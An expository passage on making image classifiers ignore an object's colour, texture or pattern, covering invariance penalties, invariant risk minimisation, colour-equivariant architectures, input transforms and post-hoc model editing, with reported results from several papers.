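weight = (share of its class × share of its paint) / share of that class in that paint

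In the example, each white van counts as 0.61 of a vehicle, each coloured van as 4.5, each white car as 2.75 and each coloured car as 0.56. With these weights, each class has 55 white and 45 coloured vehicles. The invariant model now labels 45 per cent of both white and coloured vehicles as vans, so a penalty on overall differences no longer rules it out.

### Why equal rates do not prove invariance

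The condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the example, the model wrongly calls 20 per cent of white vans and 20 per cent of coloured vans "car". It could make these mistakes on the same vans whatever their colour, in which case repainting would change no labels. But with the same error rates, it could also make them on entirely different vans in each colour, and repainting would then change the labels of 40 per cent of vans.

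*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an extreme example, which can be adapted to vans. Suppose a model labels white vans "van" only if they have a roof rack, and coloured vans "van" only if they don't. If half the vans of each colour have a rack, the model labels half of the white vans and half of the coloured ones "van". It passes the test because its labels are independent of colour, yet repainting any white van in a colour, or any coloured van white, changes its label. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often this happens.

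High accuracy limits how often repainting an object can change its label. If white and coloured vans are otherwise alike and the model recognises 99 per cent of each, at most 2 per cent of vans can change label when repainted. The penalty is therefore more informative for an accurate classifier than for a poor one.

Fawkes and Evans also show that, in almost all models with discrete variables, a function is invariant only if its inputs do not depend on the unwanted attribute. If every input depends on the attribute, a function is invariant only if it always gives the same answer. The brightness ratios on a van of a single colour may be an exception.

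### Tests on reviews and other text

Veitch and colleagues tested their penalties on text, where making counterfactual pairs is easy. They added one of two meaningless endings to common words such as "the" in clothing reviews, and linked the choice of ending to the number of stars. They then trained a language model to predict whether a review was favourable, and swapped the endings to produce exact pairs for testing. Reviewers choose their words to explain their rating, so the label causes the text, and under the theory the penalty should be applied within classes. With that penalty, swapping the endings changed the prediction for only 1.4 per cent of reviews, compared with 2.8 per cent for the best result with the overall penalty. Strong versions of the overall penalty also greatly reduced accuracy.

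In another test, the model predicted whether a product had the category tag "Clothing", and the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. Again the label caused the text, and the overall penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than it was with no penalty. The penalty within classes reduced the sensitivity, and it also helped on a standard test of whether one sentence contradicts another, where words like "not" are a misleading clue. But when λ was too large, the model gave the same answer to everything.

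### Learning from several collections

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, needs training data from several *environments*, such as cities, in which the link between paint and label varies, but it doesn't need a record of each object's paint. Suppose 90 of 100 vans and 20 of 100 cars are white in one city, and 60 of 100 vans and 40 of 100 cars in another. A white vehicle is a van 82 per cent of the time in the first city and 60 per cent in the second, so no single rule based on whiteness is best in both, though a rule based on shape can be. IRM looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best possible in every environment.

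Finding such features exactly is hard, so the practical version multiplies the network's output Φ by a number w and minimises

the sum over environments e of Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²

where Rᵉ is the prediction error in environment e. If making the output slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the penalty rises.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only shape can score at most 75 per cent. Colour matches the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test set.

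| Training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM removed most of the dependence on colour without any record of which digits were red. Removing the colour from the pictures worked even better, but that is possible only when colour doesn't help identify any class.

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found that a small change to this set-up makes the practical version of IRM fail. They reduced each picture to two facts, its shape and its colour. Shape matched the label 90 per cent of the time. Colour matched it 80 and 75 per cent of the time in the two training environments, but only 10 per cent in the test. The test error was 0.18 for an ideal version of IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the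 practical version. All three gave the same labels, because shape outweighed colour in each, but the practical version's scores depended most on colour. The calculation assumed unlimited data, so more pictures would not help. They also found IRM extremely fragile when data was limited.

IRM also needs the link between colour and vehicle type to differ between environments. Two random halves of one collection would contain nearly the same share of white vans, so comparing them would reveal nothing about paint. The same is true of two cities where equal shares of vans and cars are white.

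### Image experiments with recorded attributes

*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) compared methods on Colored MNIST, including some that use each digit's recorded colour.

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.9% |
| IRM | 50.0% |
| MMD penalty between environments, within classes | 29.4% |
| MMD penalty between colours, within classes | 69.7% |
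| The same, also within each environment | 70.4% |

IRM did no better than guessing here, 17 points below the result that Arjovsky and colleagues reported, even though Kaur and colleagues searched widely for good settings. The two MMD penalties within classes differ only in what they compare, and the set-up suggests why that matters so much. For digits with the same label, a rule that uses only colour matches the label 80 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in the other, a gap of only 10 points. The gap between red and green digits with the same label is 100 points.

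Kaur and colleagues also used photographs of toys in which the lighting was linked to the type of toy. Ordinary training reached 65.5 per cent accuracy. Penalising differences between lighting conditions raised this to 72.7 per cent when the penalty was applied overall, and to 85.4 per cent when it was applied within each class and environment. The overall penalty imposed the wrong independence condition for these data. It helped when its weight, λ, was well chosen, but at higher values accuracy fell below 40 per cent. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence condition is right for every way in which an attribute and a label can be linked.

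Makar and colleagues tested their weighted penalty on chest X-rays. They chose training pictures so that 90 per cent of the women had pneumonia and 90 per cent of the men did not, then tested on pictures in which sex and illness were unrelated. The score is the chance that a network ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary training scored 0.62, weighting alone 0.69, the unweighted penalty within classes 0.71 and the weighted penalty 0.75.

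*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) replaces MMD with a measure that also handles continuous attributes, such as the angle of a lamp. One test used pictures of land and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually matched the type of bird. When backgrounds no longer predicted the bird, ordinary training scored 73.0 per cent. Nine methods that used a record of each picture's background scored between 81.4 and 89.4 per cent, including 85.8 for a version of IRM. On this task, recording the attribute seems to have mattered more than the choice of penalty. A network trained on pictures without the link between bird and background scored 90.8 per cent.

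Kavak and colleagues also checked individual counterfactual pairs, using simple computer-drawn shapes. The network had to judge a shape's size and ignore its horizontal and vertical positions, which were both linked to size in training. The penalty almost eliminated the effect of moving a shape when both positions were recorded, but some of the effect remained when only the horizontal position was recorded.

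Of these image tests, only Colored MNIST changes an object's own surface, and it uses two colours. The others concern lighting, background, position or a patient's sex. Kaur et al. and Kavak et al. also chose their settings using pictures that lacked the training set's misleading link. A designer with only the usual photographs would not have such pictures.

### When every van is white

All these methods need at least a few exceptions to the usual link. If only one of the 100 vans were coloured, Makar and colleagues' formula would give its picture a weight of about 40, and any oddity in that picture would strongly affect training. If every van were white, the formula would divide by zero.

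A penalty within classes would have no coloured vans to compare with white ones. It could still compare white cars with coloured cars, which would stop the model from labelling every white vehicle a van. But a model that applies the label "van" only to vehicles that are both van-shaped and white would classify every training picture correctly and treat all cars alike. Its penalty would be zero, yet it would misclassify blue vans. Kavak and colleagues conclude that no method can generally remove such a bias without guidance beyond the data.

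The records also have to be detailed enough, because if the only labels are "white" and "coloured", the penalty can be zero while the model treats blue vans differently from checked ones. A program could probably record a vehicle's main colour easily, but describing patterns and lettering is harder. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that reduce the work, including one that learns from a small labelled sample to estimate the attribute for the remaining pictures.

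Another option is to generate the missing pictures and train the network to represent each class the same way regardless of attributes such as colour. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues propose a method for this in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022), but note that generation becomes harder as class and attribute become more strongly linked in the training data. If every van in the training data is white, for example, the generator may not be able to produce a realistic blue one.

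## Can the architecture guarantee invariance to colour or texture?

If every van in the training pictures is white, the pictures contain no information about what a blue van looks like. A designer can build that information into the network. For some changes of colour, the designer can prove, before training the network, that the label will stay the same. No comparable guarantee exists for texture or pattern.

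### A hue shift is a rotation

We can plot each pixel as a point in a cube whose three axes are red, green and blue, each running from 0 to 1. The greys lie on the diagonal from black (0, 0, 0) to white (1, 1, 1). Shifting a picture's hue rotates every point about this grey axis. A rotation by an angle θ turns (R, G, B) into

R′ = pR + qG + rB
G′ = rR + pG + qB
B′ = qR + rG + pB

where p = (1 + 2cos θ)/3, q = (1 − cos θ)/3 − sin θ/√3 and r = (1 − cos θ)/3 + sin θ/√3. The three coefficients add up to 1, so greys don't change.

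*Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) treats a hue shift as a rotation of a pixel's three colour values. An ordinary first layer multiplies those values by a filter's three weights and adds up the results. The paper's network applies n copies of each filter, each with its weights rotated by a different multiple of 360/n degrees. Rotating the pixel and the filter together leaves the response unchanged, so shifting the picture's hue has the same effect as rotating the filters the other way. If the shift is a multiple of 360/n degrees, the n copies give the same responses as before, in a different order.

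With n = 3, θ is 120 degrees, p and q are 0 and r is 1. The rotation therefore just moves the red value to green, the green value to blue and the blue value to red. The table shows three copies of one filter applied to an orange pixel and to its two shifted versions.

| Pixel | Filter (2, −1, 0) | Filter (0, 2, −1) | Filter (−1, 0, 2) | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange (1, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
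| Bluish green (0, 1, 0.5) | −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Violet (0.5, 0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each shift moves the first three responses round by one place, which is called equivariance. Pooling keeps only the largest of the three, which is 1.5 after every shift, so the result is invariant. Later layers reorder their filters in the same way, so the designer can delay pooling until the end of the network.

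### Keeping colour for the classes that need it

Before pooling, the order of the responses still contains the pixel's colour. Lengyel and colleagues tested whether keeping this information helps by training networks to name both the digit and the colour of handwritten digits in red, green and blue. Some of the 30 combinations were rare in training. An ordinary network scored 71.6 per cent. The equivariant network scored 91.4 per cent because it could apply what it had learned about a common red 3 to a rare green one. A network that read every digit correctly but guessed the colour would score 33 per cent. With pooling, the equivariant network scored 29.4 per cent, and an ordinary network given grey pictures scored 24.2 per cent.

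Equivariance alone doesn't keep the label fixed. When Lengyel and colleagues removed the pooling from a network trained on flowers, the network was as sensitive to hue as an ordinary one. In principle, a designer could pool the features used for the "van" score and leave those for "Granny Smith" unpooled. The "van" score wouldn't depend on hue, but the label might still change, because painting the van green could raise the "Granny Smith" score above the "van" score.

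### Accuracy and cost

Lengyel and colleagues also trained networks on photographs, some with colour jitter, and tested them on hue shifts all the way round the colour wheel. The equivariant networks in this table use three rotations in the first two of their four stages and then pool.

| Network | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, shifted | Flowers, ordinary | Flowers, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
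| Ordinary | 69.7% | 54.7% | 66.8% | 13.4% |
| Equivariant | 70.0% | 62.3% | 68.4% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary, with jitter | 69.4% | 67.1% | 68.8% | 68.4% |
| Equivariant, with jitter | 69.4% | 68.7% | 71.7% | 71.4% |

Colour jitter helped more than the architecture did. The architecture guarantees invariance only to hue shifts of 120 and 240 degrees, and accuracy on flowers fell steeply between them. Jitter improved accuracy at these intermediate shifts, and combining it with the architecture worked best. On flowers, the equivariant network needed only slight jitter to become robust, because its architecture already handled the large shifts.

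Making two stages equivariant raised the computation for each picture from 3.6 billion multiplications to 7.4 billion, and making all four equivariant raised it to 10.3 billion. Keeping the number of weights roughly constant left fewer distinct filters, which may be why the fully equivariant network scored only 66.9 per cent on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

### Saturation and luminance

A hue shift can't turn a white van red, because it leaves white unchanged. Turning white into red requires a change in saturation (how vivid a colour is) and luminance (how light it is). Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024) extended the method to saturation and luminance in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*. They shift the colours of the picture instead of the filters, using a colour system that stores hue, saturation and luminance as separate numbers.

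The change greatly reduced errors on pictures of tissue from different hospitals, which vary in saturation. On pictures from a hospital absent from the training data, an ordinary network misclassified 28.9 per cent, Lengyel and colleagues' network 28.8 per cent, and the saturation-equivariant network 16.1 per cent. But the saturation-equivariant network did worse on some ordinary photographs. Its error rate on Caltech-101, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, was 41.6 per cent, compared with 32.7 per cent for an ordinary network.

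Unlike hue, saturation has a lowest and a highest value. Raising a saturation of 0.8 by 0.5 would give 1.3, so the program clips it to 1. Lowering it again gives 0.5 instead of 0.8, which breaks the exact match that equivariance requires. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, solve this by placing saturation on a circle:

saturation = ½ + ½ sin φ

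As φ goes round the circle, saturation rises to 1, falls to 0 and rises again, so no shift can take it out of range. The equivariance error fell from 0.445 to about 0.000005, and the error rate on the tissue pictures fell to 12.1 per cent.

The guarantee now covers steps round the circle, which differ from ordinary changes in saturation. A quarter turn can raise a saturation of 0.5 to 1, but it lowers a saturation of 1 to 0.5. The researchers treat luminance in a similar way, and there the difference seems to affect accuracy. When they darkened photographs of cars, the error rate of their luminance-equivariant network rose from 20.3 to 81.4 per cent, hardly better than an ordinary network's 83.7. A version equivariant to both hue and luminance had an error rate of 55.6 per cent on the darkened photographs.

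The memory and time needed for training also rise quickly when a network combines several kinds of shift. With four shifts each of hue, saturation and luminance, every filter has 64 versions, and training took about 32 times as much memory and ran about 12 times slower than with a single version.

### Gaps in the colour guarantee

Adding more rotations narrows the gaps between the guaranteed hue shifts, but never closes them. In Lengyel and colleagues' design, the computation also grows with the square of the number of rotations.

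Clipping affects hue shifts too. Rotating pure red by 90 degrees gives (0.33, 0.91, −0.24), but a pixel can't have a negative amount of blue. Clipping the blue to 0 and rotating back gives (0.94, 0.22, 0.08), which is no longer pure red. Lengyel and colleagues' method avoids this only with one or three rotations. The practical effect can be small. On a test with simple computer-drawn scenes, their four-rotation network had an error rate of 0.6 per cent, while the 2024 network by Yang and colleagues, which avoids clipping for hue, made no errors.

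The proof also assumes that the hue of the whole picture shifts, but repainting the van changes only the van. In the middle of a door, a filter covers only paint, so its copies still swap responses. At the van's outline, the filter covers both van and road, and only the van has changed, so the new responses are not just a reordering of the old ones.

The computer-drawn scenes were also used to test this case. The training pictures used half of the available colours. The test pictures gave the object a colour from the other half but kept the floor and walls in colours used in training. An ordinary network misclassified 26.7 per cent of the test pictures, Lengyel and colleagues' three-rotation network misclassified 0.05 per cent, and the 2024 network with four hue shifts misclassified none. Equivariance therefore seems to work well for a single recoloured object, at least when the object is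 one solid colour and the scene is simple.

### Why texture and pattern are different

An architecture can guarantee invariance to a change in an object's appearance only if a program can compute, from the picture alone, how that change would alter the picture. This is possible for hue. Under white light, rotating the colours in a picture of a matte object gives the picture the camera would have taken if the object had been painted in the rotated colours, both in shadow and in sunlight.

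This shortcut doesn't work for a new texture or pattern. A white panel with a shading of 0.3 can look as bright as a grey one with a shading of 0.8. But if a painter covers both with paint of albedo 0.5, the first has a brightness of 0.15 and the second 0.40. The program would have to know the shading to choose between them. It would also need the object's outline, to know where the paint stops, and its three-dimensional shape, because painted stripes bend with the bodywork.

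The program could avoid estimating the shading, because repainting multiplies each pixel's brightness by the ratio of its new albedo to its old one. If one solid colour replaces another, the ratio in each colour channel is the same all over the van. Taking logarithms turns this ratio into an added constant, which cancels out in any filter whose weights add up to zero. This would guarantee invariance to a change of solid colour everywhere except at the van's outline. Lengyel and colleagues describe an earlier network that uses logarithms in a similar way to handle changes of light.

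With patterns, the factor can differ at every pixel. A van that covers 12,544 pixels has 2^12,544 possible patterns in black and white alone, which is far too many for a network to keep a copy of each filter for every pattern. Even if it could, pooling over all of them would leave only the outline and the background.

### Changing the input instead

A designer can also alter the input so that less information about the surface reaches the network. Each option in the table removes different information.

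| Input | Unaffected by | Still affected by | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Colour changes that keep brightness the same | Texture, pattern, light and dark paint | Hue and saturation |
| Edge map | Most solid repaintings, while the outline still shows | Edges of painted marks | Colour and smooth shading |
| Estimated shading | Paint, if the separation is perfect | Paint mistaken for shading | Colour, texture and pattern |
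| Average over repaintings | Approximately, paint like that in the set | Unfamiliar paint | Surface evidence for every class |
| Measured depth | Nearly all paint | Paint that disturbs the sensor | Colour, texture and pattern |

*Greyscale* conversion doesn't guarantee full invariance to colour. A common conversion gives red a weight of 0.30, green 0.59 and blue 0.11, so pure red becomes a darker grey than pure green. A plain average of the three values is unaffected by a hue shift that rotates colours about the grey axis, because the rotation doesn't change their sum (unless values are clipped). Neither conversion removes a pattern of black and white checks.

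A network has to be trained on grey pictures to do well on them. In *The Shape of Events*, a network trained in colour scored 73.9 per cent on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 62.4 per cent on grey ones. In the 2024 comparison by Yang and colleagues, networks trained on grey pictures had error rates within 1.2 percentage points of those of colour networks on all six collections of photographs. Removing colour therefore has little effect on accuracy for many everyday classes, though it severely reduced accuracy on the coloured digits.

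Showing a network grey pictures also doesn't remove what it has learned about colour. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that an object's typical colour could still be read from the features of five networks shown grey pictures, though less accurately than with colour pictures.

*Edge maps* mark the places where brightness changes sharply. Changing a van from solid blue to solid green leaves most of its edges in place, but painting it in checks adds hundreds. The edge map may also lose part of the outline if the new paint matches the background. In *The Shape of Events*, a network trained only on edge maps of ImageNet scored 55.8 per cent, 18 points below the network trained on colour images. Another network, trained on recordings from a camera that detects changes in brightness, scored 48.4 per cent.

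Edges can be more useful as a guide during training. The same study trained a network on ordinary pictures and rewarded it for matching the edge network's answers as well as the correct labels. It scored 71.1 per cent on ordinary pictures. Under hue shifts, its accuracy averaged 66.1 per cent, compared with 61.8 per cent without this guidance. Its shape bias rose only from 21 to 27 per cent.

*Separating albedo from shading* would be ideal if it worked perfectly, since the classifier could then use only the shading. But Baslamisli, Liu and colleagues (2020) note in *Physics-based Shading Reconstruction for Intrinsic Image Decomposition* that neural networks estimate shading less well than albedo, because traces of the albedo remain in the shading estimate. This task needs the shading, which albedo maps leave out.

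Their method looks for changes of paint by comparing colour ratios at neighbouring points. Shading multiplies red and green equally, so it cancels out of

log(R/G) at one point − log(R/G) at the next

A result far from zero indicates a change of paint. The program repeats the calculation for the other pairs of colours and calculates shading only where the paint seems constant. It then fills in the gaps smoothly, and a neural network refines the result. The method improved shading estimates on several standard tests.

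The first step would fail on black and white checks. White and black paint each reflect red and green equally, so the logarithm of the red-to-green ratio is zero for both. The program would therefore treat the border between two squares as shading, and the neural network would have to correct the mistake. Baslamisli and colleagues measured the quality of the separation but not how accurately a classifier works with the result.

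*Averaging over synthetic repaintings* means repainting the picture in many ways, classifying every version and averaging the scores. With the three hue shifts of 120 degrees, the average is exactly invariant to those shifts, because a shifted picture produces the same three versions as the original. Lengyel and colleagues tried combining the results for shifted copies of the whole picture, but their early experiments were not promising.

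Textures from paintings don't form a closed set like this. Style transfer keeps much of the arrangement of light and dark, so a checked van in the style of a painting may still look checked. Averaging would then reduce the effect of the checks without removing it. The computation also grows with the number of versions.

A network trained on synthetic repaintings needs less computation once training is finished, because it classifies each picture only once. *The Shape of Events* trained a network on both ordinary pictures and the stylised ones that Geirhos and colleagues introduced. Its accuracy was 7.1 points higher than the ordinary network's on sketches, but only 0.5 points higher under hue shifts and 1.7 points lower on ordinary pictures. Varying the painting style in training evidently prepares a network for hue shifts much less well than varying the hues would.

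Such training can also remove information that a task needs. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) describes a robot-control model trained on pictures with altered lighting and colour. On one set of tasks, it succeeded in 89.8 per cent of trials with colour pictures and 90.5 per cent with grey ones, so it had apparently stopped using colour. Ordinary tests would not have revealed this, because the tasks rarely required the robot to tell objects of the same shape apart by colour. A robot asked to fetch the red mug rather than the blue one would need to use colour.

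### Depth from sensors and from photographs

Ordinary paint hardly changes the output of a laser scanner or depth camera, though very dark or mirror-like paint can leave gaps because it returns too little light to the sensor. A classifier that uses only depth can't distinguish a police van from any other van of the same shape.

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, measured how well a classifier can recognise objects from shape alone. They used a network to estimate the depth of each pixel in a photograph, kept only the pixels belonging to the object, and trained a ResNet18 on the resulting depth maps. They also trained ResNet18s on grey patches of the object's surface and on scrambled pictures that kept only the colours. They chose three groups of ImageNet classes by hand.

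| Classes | Depth and outline | Texture patches | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 defined mainly by shape | 90% | 84% | 71% |
| 14 defined mainly by texture | 64% | 81% | 65% |
| 17 defined mainly by colour | 70% | 73% | 82% |

Depth and outline worked well for the first group, which included vehicles. A classifier restricted to depth and outline would lose a lot of accuracy on the other two groups. These scores are also much higher than they would be on all of ImageNet, because there were only 12 to 17 classes to choose from.

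Ge and colleagues estimated depth from ordinary photographs, so paint could still affect the result. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, collected almost 3,000 scenes in which something flat looks three-dimensional. Leading methods were all fooled by some of the illusions, whether they used one view, two or several. Two views do help with painted illusions, though. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) points out that standard two-view methods did very well in Yao and colleagues' tests on illusions such as printed pictures, because the texture has to match between the views.

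When a model estimates depth from a single view, an ordinary printed pattern may mainly affect the estimated distance. *What the Averages Hide* (2026) compared recordings of a flat surface with and without a printed pattern. All 11 single-view models made larger errors in overall scale when the pattern was present, but the relative depths hardly changed. The recordings were made separately, so something other than the pattern may have contributed. Scale errors matter little to a classifier that needs only an object's form, but one that also relies on size could mistake a van for a toy.

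## Can a trained model be edited or instructed to ignore a surface?

Designers often discover only after training a classifier that an object's surface misleads it. Collecting new pictures and retraining can be slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to change the trained model. They can alter some of its weights or remove information from its features. If the model accepts text, they can also tell it which parts of a picture to use.

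### The wooden wheel

In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues introduced the idea of directly rewriting a classifier's rules. They adapted Bau and colleagues' 2020 method for image generators, which could replace every dome in the generated pictures with a tree.

Suppose a classifier recognises cars partly by their wheels and fails when the wheels are wooden. The designer takes a photograph of a car and makes a copy in which the wheels look wooden. The edit then has four steps:

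1. Choose one layer of the network.
2. Run the altered picture through the network and record the features that enter this layer at the positions of the wheels. These are the *keys*, k*.
3. Run the original picture through the network and record the features that leave the layer at the same positions. These are the *values*, v*.
4. Change the layer's weights so that the keys produce the values.

After the edit, the later layers should receive roughly the same features from a wooden wheel as from an ordinary one. The edit doesn't use the label "car", so it should also help the model classify scooters and trucks with wooden wheels.

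The new weights are

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

- W is the layer's table of weights before the edit and W′ is the table after it. The table has n columns, one for each feature that enters the layer, and m rows, one for each feature that leaves it.
- d is a list of n numbers that describes what the wooden-wheel keys have in common. Formally, it is their top eigenvector, the direction in which they are strongest.
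- C is an n × n table that records how strongly features occur, alone and together, in other pictures. The program multiplies each key k by its own transpose, kkᵀ, and adds up the results. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C.
- Λ is a list of m numbers. The program adjusts it step by step until the keys produce outputs as close as possible to the values.
- The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying the column Λ by the row (C⁻¹d)ᵀ gives a table in which every row is a multiple of the same list, which mathematicians call a *rank-one* table.

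A rank-one edit to a linear layer changes the layer's output for a key k by Λ times the number (C⁻¹d)ᵀk, so the output is unchanged when that number is zero. When Santurkar and colleagues dropped the rank-one restriction, the edits worked much less well, apparently because the network overfitted the few example pictures.

### An edit with two features

Suppose a linear layer receives one feature for wheels and one for wood, and passes both on unchanged. An ordinary wheel has the key (1, 0), a plank has (0, 1) and a wooden wheel has (1, 1). The designer wants the wooden wheel to produce (1, 0), the same value as an ordinary wheel.

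Suppose also that the other pictures contain nine ordinary wheels and one plank. C then has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The length of d doesn't matter, because Λ makes up for it, so we can take d = (1, 1). Then

C⁻¹d = (1/9, 1)

For the wooden wheel, (C⁻¹d)ᵀk is 1/9 + 1 = 10/9. The output has to change by (0, −1), so Λ is (0, −1) divided by 10/9, or (0, −0.9). The wheel output stays as it was, and the new wood output is

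−0.1 × wheel + 0.1 × wood

The last column of the table gives the result if the program ignores the other pictures and uses d in place of C⁻¹d.

| Object | Output before | Output after | Output after, ignoring C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden wheel | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Ordinary wheel | (1, 0) | (1, −0.1) | (1, −0.5) |
| Plank | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.5) |

Both versions correct the wooden wheel, but the version with C disturbs the other objects less overall. The squared changes for the nine ordinary wheels and the plank sum to 0.9 with C and 2.5 without it, because C moves most of the change onto features that are rare in the other pictures.

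The plank still loses nine tenths of its wood feature. An edit meant for wheels could therefore make the model worse at recognising a class such as ImageNet's "wooden spoon". Real layers receive hundreds of features, which usually makes it easier to separate wooden wheels from other wooden things.

### Snowy roads and an "iPod" label

Santurkar and colleagues first tried to help VGG16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, recognise vehicles in snow. They took one picture of a police van, marked the road by hand and replaced it with a snow texture. They then edited the network so that its features for snowy road matched those for ordinary road.

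They tested the edited network on real photographs from seven other classes, including fire trucks, school buses and traffic lights, with about 20 pictures for most classes. The edit reduced errors across several classes, but *fine-tuning* the network (training it further) on the same example did not.

A network that treats snow as road might do worse on classes where snow is useful evidence, such as skis. Of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures, 246 contained snow. The network's accuracy on these fell from 92.27 to 91.05 per cent, which means it classified three fewer pictures correctly.

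The other test used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. If someone sticks a note reading "iPod" on a teapot, CLIP may classify the teapot as an iPod. The researchers photographed six household objects with such a note attached. They then used a single pair of pictures to edit the network so that the word produced the same features as a blank area. The edit corrected every error the note had caused. Fine-tuning several layers also corrected many of the errors, but the network then associated the word "iPod" with teapots or became less accurate on real iPods.

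Lettering is part of an object's surface, so the iPod test is closer to repainting an object than the snow test, which changed the road and not the vehicle. But the iPod test was very small, with six objects and one word.

### A larger test, and what it left out

To test many more edits, Santurkar and colleagues automated the production of altered pictures. One program found all the regions showing a given thing, such as grass or a wheel, and another gave those regions a new style. The eight styles included wood, graffiti, gravel, fur and snow. Each edit used three or ten pairs of pictures from a single class. The researchers then counted how many of the errors caused by the new style the edit removed:

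errors corrected = (errors before the edit − errors after it) / errors before the edit

The score is 100 per cent if no errors remain and negative if the edit causes more errors than it removes.

With only three pairs, editing often removed more than 20 per cent of the errors in classes not used in the edit. It also helped with different pictures of the same style, such as other kinds of wood. Fine-tuning helped the class used for training but usually caused more errors than it fixed in the other classes. Fine-tuning on more pictures often made the results for those classes worse.

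The edits needed more data than the three pairs. The researchers used 30 per cent of the altered pictures, including some from other classes, to choose the layer and other settings for each edit. They considered only settings that lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points, and made no edit if none qualified. A designer with one altered photograph and no other pictures to test the edit on might get worse results.

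They also removed by hand the cases in which the altered thing was essential to the label, such as dogs when the label was a breed, or people when the label was a suit or other clothing. Otherwise, some edits would have trained the network to ignore changes that alter the correct label. But they excluded any case where the altered region overlapped heavily with the labelled object. The test therefore provides evidence about parts of objects and their surroundings, such as wheels and grass, but little evidence about repainting a whole van.

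### What one edit covers

Suppose a classifier is edited so that black and white checks on a van produce the same features as white bodywork. It should then give the checked van the same label as a white one, and perhaps do the same for slightly different checks. The edit doesn't address tartan or sign-writing. It could also change how the classifier labels objects that normally have checks, such as crossword puzzles.

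A designer could make further edits for tartan, lettering and so on, but only a limited number. If a linear layer receives n features, fixing its outputs for n independent keys fixes all of its weights. Long before that, the edits would probably start to interfere with one another and with the rest of what the network has learned.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, explain why unfamiliar surfaces are especially hard to edit. The table C protects old associations by recording which features other pictures use. If none of those pictures contains anything like the new surface, part of its key may lie outside the features that C describes, and the formula then cannot fully separate the new association from the old ones. The designer also needs at least δ/ε² examples to estimate the key, where δ measures how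 much the new surface varies and ε is the error the designer will accept. Halving the acceptable error therefore quadruples this minimum.

Yang and colleagues therefore use editing more narrowly, to correct faults that a network learned from its training pictures. They added a distracting pattern to some pictures of one class and trained a network on them. The network became more accurate on that class when the pattern was present, which suggests it used the pattern as evidence. They then compared the network's scores for a picture with the pattern and a copy without it, and edited the layer that seemed most responsible for the difference.

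They also tested photographs of skin, in which many harmless marks had a coloured patch nearby. The table gives accuracy for the affected class. A smaller accuracy gap between pictures with and without the pattern or patch means the network relies on it less.

| Pictures | Cleaned examples | Before: without, with | After: without, with | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) | 1 | 94.4%, 100.0% | 94.3%, 96.2% | 94.0% → 92.9% |
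| ImageNet | 1 | 81.3%, 91.7% | 81.7%, 85.8% | 69.0% → 67.5% |
| Skin | 10 | 61.5%, 87.5% | 61.0%, 62.5% | 79.0% → 80.0% |

With 20 cleaned pictures, the gap on CIFAR-10 almost disappeared and overall accuracy returned to 94.0 per cent. On ImageNet, the gap shrank to about two points. The best layer to edit varied, whereas earlier work had usually edited the last one. These results are good evidence that an edit can remove a network's reliance on a known mark. The network had seen these marks in training, so the results do not show that it would cope with a paint job it had never seen.

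### Changing a single weight

In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) change only one weight for each class. They copy the network and train the copy's last layer to recognise the unwanted feature, such as a water background, as if it were a class. This identifies the connection that contributes most to recognising the feature and least to recognising anything else. They then change the corresponding weight in the original network.

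Let w be that weight and S the sum of the squares of all the weights that feed the same output. The replacement is

w′ = −(S − w² + 1)/w

If the weights are 2, 1 and 1, and the first is the one to change, then S is 6 and w′ is −(6 − 4 + 1)/2 = −1.5. This choice makes the surface that divides one class from the others perpendicular to its old position. That can be too drastic, so the method allows a mixture,

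r × w′ + (1 − r) × w

where r runs from 0 (no change) to 1. With r = 0.13, the weight of 2 becomes about 1.55.

Hakemi and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which some combinations of label and unwanted feature were rare. Each network's score is for the combination on which it did worst.

| Task | Unwanted feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
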